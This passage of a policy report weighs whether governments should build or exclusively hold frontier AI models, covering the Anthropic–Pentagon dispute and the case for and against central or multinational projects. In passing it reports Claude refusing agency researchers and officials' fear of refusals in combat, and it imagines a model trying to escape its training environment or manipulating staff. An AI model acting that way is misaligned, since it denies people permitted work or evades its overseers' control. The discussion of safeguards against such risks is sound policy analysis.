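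States might compromise by limiting how many chips each closed site may hold, and checking deliveries and power supply from outside. Inspectors would not see the work, but they could estimate the most that a secret programme could do there. The number of closed sites would then matter as much as their size. Five sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents each would together hold as much computing power as the secret project in Plan A, without the state having to smuggle any chips.

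## Should governments alone hold the most capable models?

Rivals who cannot enter a military data centre cannot tell whether the state is training a model there or running one it bought. The United States openly buys frontier models for classified work. Keeping the strongest models for governments alone would go much further. Four arrangements are easy to confuse:

| Arrangement | What the state gets | Example | Who else can refuse |
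|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | A company's model, sometimes adapted | The Pentagon's agreements with eight technology companies | The supplier, though the state may replace it |
| Early access | Use of a model before its release | Voluntary previews under June's executive order | The developer, at least on paper |
| Exclusive access | A model or version that nobody else may use | ClaudeGov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national-security customers | The supplier, through its contract |
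| Building | Its own weights, chips and staff | The Genesis Mission's scientific models, in part | Nobody outside the state |

### What the US government has

Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, describes how quickly military use grew. In June 2024 Anthropic said it was the first company to deploy frontier models on classified government networks. In July 2025 it and three other American companies signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services in its classified systems from eight companies, including xAI and Google but no longer Anthropic.

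The public knows little about what the military does with these models. Al Jazeera reported that US forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. ClaudeGov refuses less often than the ordinary version of Claude when it handles classified material, which makes it more permissive but not necessarily more capable.

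Civilian agencies mostly buy the same AI products as businesses. OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available for government work in August through ChatGPT Enterprise (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). Anthropic agreed in October to give federal, state and local bodies a 40% discount, and it says about 500 of them already use Claude, according to Business Today.

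The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, comes closer to having the government build its own models. It directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data and train models for research. But a model that predicts how a fusion plasma behaves may be the best in the world at that task and still be useless for finding flaws in hospital software.

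On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it will not work as an AI research laboratory. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* lists the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the Federal Trade Commission among the task force's leaders. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role, which would mean early February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. It will also review how the government learns of breaches and other AI incidents.

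In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a share. Trump flatly rejected nationalising frontier laboratories in a *TIME* interview but said he might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*.

A 5% stake in OpenAI would give the government a financial interest in decisions it already influences, such as which companies' models reach the market and when. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* quotes a Cato Institute analyst who compares this to a referee having a stake in the teams. A stake of that size would not normally let officials direct OpenAI's research or reserve its models for government use.

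### Has any state built one?

None of these American arrangements is evidence that the government has trained its own general-purpose frontier model. A classified one could exist, but it would need the chips, power and researchers described in the last section, and the government would find it hard to hire hundreds of well-known engineers unnoticed.

State-funded laboratories elsewhere have built large models. The government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced the 1.75-trillion-parameter Wu Dao 2.0 in 2021. In 2023, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, one of the strongest open models of its day, though weaker than GPT-4. Staying at the frontier is harder than building one large model, because it requires paying for a better one every few months.

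China's best-known models of 2026 come from companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai. Many have open weights, so the Chinese army can download and run them on its own machines without a contract. A Chinese law of 2017 also requires organisations to support state intelligence work, which makes it hard for a company to refuse. The smuggling investigations described earlier found that many buyers of restricted chips had ties to the government or defence industry, but sales records do not show what anyone trained on the chips. This evidence is not enough to infer a secret Chinese frontier project or to rule one out.

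### When a supplier says no

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much control a supplier keeps once a state depends on its model. During contract negotiations in early 2026, Anthropic asked for two exceptions to military use of Claude: fully autonomous weapons, because it considered current models too unreliable, and mass surveillance of Americans, which it called a violation of fundamental rights.

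On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for those such as the Pentagon to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
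|---|---|---|
| Court | A federal district court in California | The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Whose interference the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August: the designation was unlawful | 25 September: the designation was lawful, by two votes to one |
| Result | The court permanently blocked this designation and the wider ban on contractors | The Pentagon may keep removing Anthropic's products from its systems and contracts |

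The Californian judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record behind the government's actions as "slim." The appeals court saw no retaliation. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

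In Washington, the Pentagon presented evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had warned that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that a refusal during a battle could lead to deaths. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority considered this fear reasonable and did not require hostile intent, but the dissenting judge would have required it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

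The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov after deployment. A supplier with no access to a copy on a classified network cannot monitor or cut off the people using it. The supplier can influence how the model is used only through its training, the contract terms and any later updates. The majority treated that influence as a possible risk to military operations.

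This gives a state a practical reason to want its own model. Officials who cannot tolerate a supplier's refusals can find a supplier with fewer conditions or train a model that has none. The Pentagon chose the first option, which was easier. Neither court ordered Anthropic to change Claude, but the Pentagon had eight other companies to work with. Anthropic's limits therefore kept the Pentagon from using Claude for some purposes, but did not prevent it from pursuing those purposes with other models.

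Anthropic could afford to refuse because its share of the 2025 contracts was worth at most $200 million, about 0.4% of the $47 billion in annualised revenue it reported in May 2026. However, it says the designation cost it billions in lost business. A start-up with one large military customer would probably have given in.

Supporters of the Pentagon object to a company having any such influence. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the President and the public, and that a vendor's conditions can endanger an operation even if the vendor means no harm. This argument is strong for battlefield decisions but weaker for domestic surveillance, where officials are watching the citizens they are supposed to answer to. It is also a better argument for limits written by Congress than for leaving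 the matter to the Pentagon.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the ruling could let the government use the law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its needs. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

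The public learned about the argument over surveillance because a private company could refuse in public and sue. In a state laboratory, an official would have the same argument with an employee who holds a security clearance, and the public would be less likely to learn about it.

### The case for one state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a start-up should not run a superintelligence programme, just as it should not run a nuclear arsenal. He expected the US government to take charge of frontier AI by 2027 or 2028, probably by working with the companies much as the Pentagon works with aircraft makers.

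He first argues that if a foreign intelligence service can copy the weights, the country that paid for the training run gains little from its lead. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and national security, similarly warned that cheap attacks could put an expensive data centre out of action for months and that foreign spies could reach the models inside. Companies struggle to screen staff for spies or protect a building from sabotage, while states already do both for nuclear weapons. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that stopping a determined state from stealing weights may be impossible without government help.

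A single project could also slow down more easily. Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of its closest domestic rival and six months ahead of the best Chinese company. If the leader stops for safety work, it loses first place after two months. If the government combines the two American companies, the project can spend nearly six months on safety before a foreign rival catches up. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that the project could apply one set of rules for pausing, without the risk that a less careful company would overtake it.

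Aschenbrenner also argues that a technology that could decide wars should belong to institutions with courts, elections and a chain of command, rather than to the heads of AI companies, whom voters did not choose. The Pentagon's supporters make the same argument about Claude.

The US government might not need to nationalise AI companies to become the only developer of frontier models. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the President require companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. If the government used the Act to take most of the chips, private companies could not train frontier models even though no law forbade it. She notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this without approval from Congress or the courts. Bostrom fears that a pause could lead to a government takeover of this kind, but using the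 Act would not require a pause.

### The case against

The security argument depends on a state project keeping its secrets. The Manhattan Project had soldiers, censorship and a remote site, and Klaus Fuchs still passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. A national project would put the most valuable model in one place, and every intelligence service would know where to look. *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, describes the net effect on security as unclear, because more resources would go into defence but the project would also attract more serious attacks.

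Governments can give companies much of the same protection without owning the project. Counter-intelligence officers could help vet staff, and a licence could require secure buildings. The risk of theft is therefore a good reason for governments to help secure the project, but a weaker reason for them to control it.

A national project might also provoke the rival it was meant to outrun. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any great power would act to stop another from building an AI that could defeat it. It could steal the work, hack the training run to corrupt it or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A huge government site would be a visible target and would make the government's intentions obvious.

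*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the belief that justifies a race to build superintelligence also makes the race dangerous. Racing makes sense only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But if it would, rivals have reason to attack before they lose, developers have reason to neglect control of the system, and the winners could overpower their own democratic institutions.

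They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which both states would rather hold back together than race alone. Bostrom's warning about secret cheating used a prisoner's dilemma, where each would rather cheat. The difference matters a great deal, as some invented payoffs show:

| What happens | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| You race alone | 3 | 5 |
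| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| You hold back alone | 0 | 0 |

Let *q* be the chance that the other state holds back. In the trust dilemma, holding back is better when 4*q* > 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above two-thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma the condition is 4*q* > 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), which no probability satisfies. If states face a trust dilemma, as Katzke and Futerman argue, they mainly need reassurance about each other, which inspections could supply. They also need a credible threat of punishment if Bostrom's version, the prisoner's dilemma, is right. Leaders who fear losing control of the technology are in something like a trust dilemma, but those who expect to control it may prefer winning the race to mutual restraint.

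A central project would also have fewer outside critics. If it were classified, it would choose its own testers, and without domestic competitors there would be no rival claims to compare with its own.

Forethought's main concern is that a single project would concentrate power. With several developers, a government or executive who wants to misuse one model must contend with others of similar strength. A single project would remove those rivals and give the best AI to an organisation that already has an army, which is when an AI-enabled coup looks most plausible. Forethought also thinks that merging Western projects might reduce racing among them but intensify the race with China. It tentatively concludes that centralising would be a mistake.

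Aschenbrenner could answer that companies concentrate power too, and that soldiers and officials swear to uphold a constitution while executives do not. This argument is stronger against one dominant company than against an industry in which open models follow a few months behind. In that industry, the state would be replacing real competition with checks that depend on its own good behaviour.

### Safeguards inside a central project

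Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralised US frontier AI project less dangerous if one goes ahead, but takes no position on whether it should. She borrows most of her answers from nuclear regulation, aviation and intelligence work.

Warnings have to reach top decision-makers quickly. Technical teams would report every few months, and also whenever a model showed a listed capability or the project's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor. If effective compute grew 64-fold, reporting at every doubling would produce six reports, while reporting at every sixfold increase would produce two. Urgent warnings could use a system like CRITIC, which American agencies built for intelligence about imminent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for such intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one.

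The pause rules would work from the bottom up. Suppose an engineer on a night shift sees a model trying to break out of its training environment:

1. The engineer tells a designated duty officer, who halts the run. The project keeps this officer away from the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people.
2. Within an hour, the engineer sends a justification to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams.
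3. If they find the warning credible, it goes to the project's board and a senior official within a few more hours.
4. Before training resumes, the technical team must make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that continuing is safe enough. A supermajority of the board has to accept it.

The President could also order a halt. The board would vote at planned checkpoints as well, such as before training starts, before staff use the model and before it gets access to new systems. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, because giving every employee the power to stop a run invites sabotage. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody yet knows how to make a complete safety case for models much stronger than those of 2025, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause.

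Employees who disagree with their managers would have a protected dissent channel. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a three-person panel, ideally outside the employee's chain of command, reviews technical objections. The AI project would add a representative who argues the case so the objector can stay anonymous. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to extend whistleblower law to these channels because it is unclear whether existing protections cover them.

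Congress would create the board and give it binding powers. She models its membership on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. Unlike that board, which can only make recommendations about nuclear sites, hers could forbid a training run. A special inspector general would audit the project and report to Congress, with secret passages removed from the public version.

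### Which safeguards survive classification?

Classification affects these protections unequally:

| Safeguard | Does it work in secret? | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation of warnings | Yes, since intelligence agencies already do this | Any chance to prepare for the danger |
| Pause rules | Yes, if leaders obey them | Any way to tell whether a pause took place |
| Protected dissent | Partly, through internal panels and inspectors general | Warnings from staff who would otherwise speak publicly |
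| Binding board | Partly, if the law guarantees its members access | The reasons for its decisions |
| Oversight by Congress | Partly, through a few informed members | Public debate and most expert advice |
| Outside testing | Only by people with clearances | Independent discoveries and replication |

Secrecy does the most damage to protections that help other people control the project's leaders, and the least to those that help the leaders control the project. For example, a system for escalating concerns is no use when the concern is about the President, because it only speeds up the warning's delivery to the President.

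Legislative oversight has failed under secrecy before. Most members of Congress voted money for the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was. Harry Truman, who had led a Senate inquiry into wartime spending, learned little about the bomb even as vice-president, until he became president in April 1945.

Courts may not make up for this. In Anthropic's case, the majority on the Washington court read ambiguous law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. It also excused the Pentagon's failure to follow required procedures as harmless. Courts would defer to the government in the same way if a dismissed engineer or overruled board member sued, and that person would probably have less public evidence.

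Congress could require the project to publish its pause rules, the number of halts each year, the board's vote totals and how much computing hardware it has, none of which would reveal how to build the model. Congress could also give board members a legal right to brief named congressional leaders if the executive ignores a board vote. These measures would make abuse easier to notice, though a government prepared to break the law could falsify the numbers.

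### Would several governments be safer than one?

A multinational project is meant to reduce the threat that one state's project poses to others. In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose that a single secure facility, supported by its member states, be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. This goes further than a research partnership such as CERN, Europe's particle physics laboratory, which does not bar physics research elsewhere.

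Forethought has examined a looser precedent, Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its allies founded in 1964. The United States initially held about 61% of the investment, and a later agreement gave other members more influence. An AI version could let the United States keep the largest share while allies gained votes, access and a right to inspect. A US president seems more likely to accept this arrangement than equal control.

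Allied members would provide a check that a purely national board cannot. If a US president ordered the project to help with domestic repression, officials from other countries working on site could report it to their own governments. But the check depends on whether they can stop the work. If all the chips are in Texas, the US could shut its partners out and continue without them. The partners would need some of the chips and copies of the weights on their own territory, or a system in which several members must approve each major training run.

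Allies have reason to ask for such terms, because a promise of access may not last if US policy changes. Britain sent scientists to help build the atomic bomb, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from the results. In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred allied citizens from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 along with everyone else abroad.

Adding members to a consortium also means more people who can steal the model. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, came to Los Alamos as part of the British team. A consortium would need common vetting rules, and its strictest members might refuse to share weights with the least secure.

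An alliance that excluded China would still be threatening to it, perhaps more so because the alliance would combine more chips and talent. Including China would remove that threat and let each side see the other's work directly. But it would also require the two governments to share what each most wants to keep from the other, and they might use what they learned in secret projects at home. Joint inspection of separate, limited programmes requires less trust than joint development, since each state can keep its own model weights while the other checks how far its programme has advanced.
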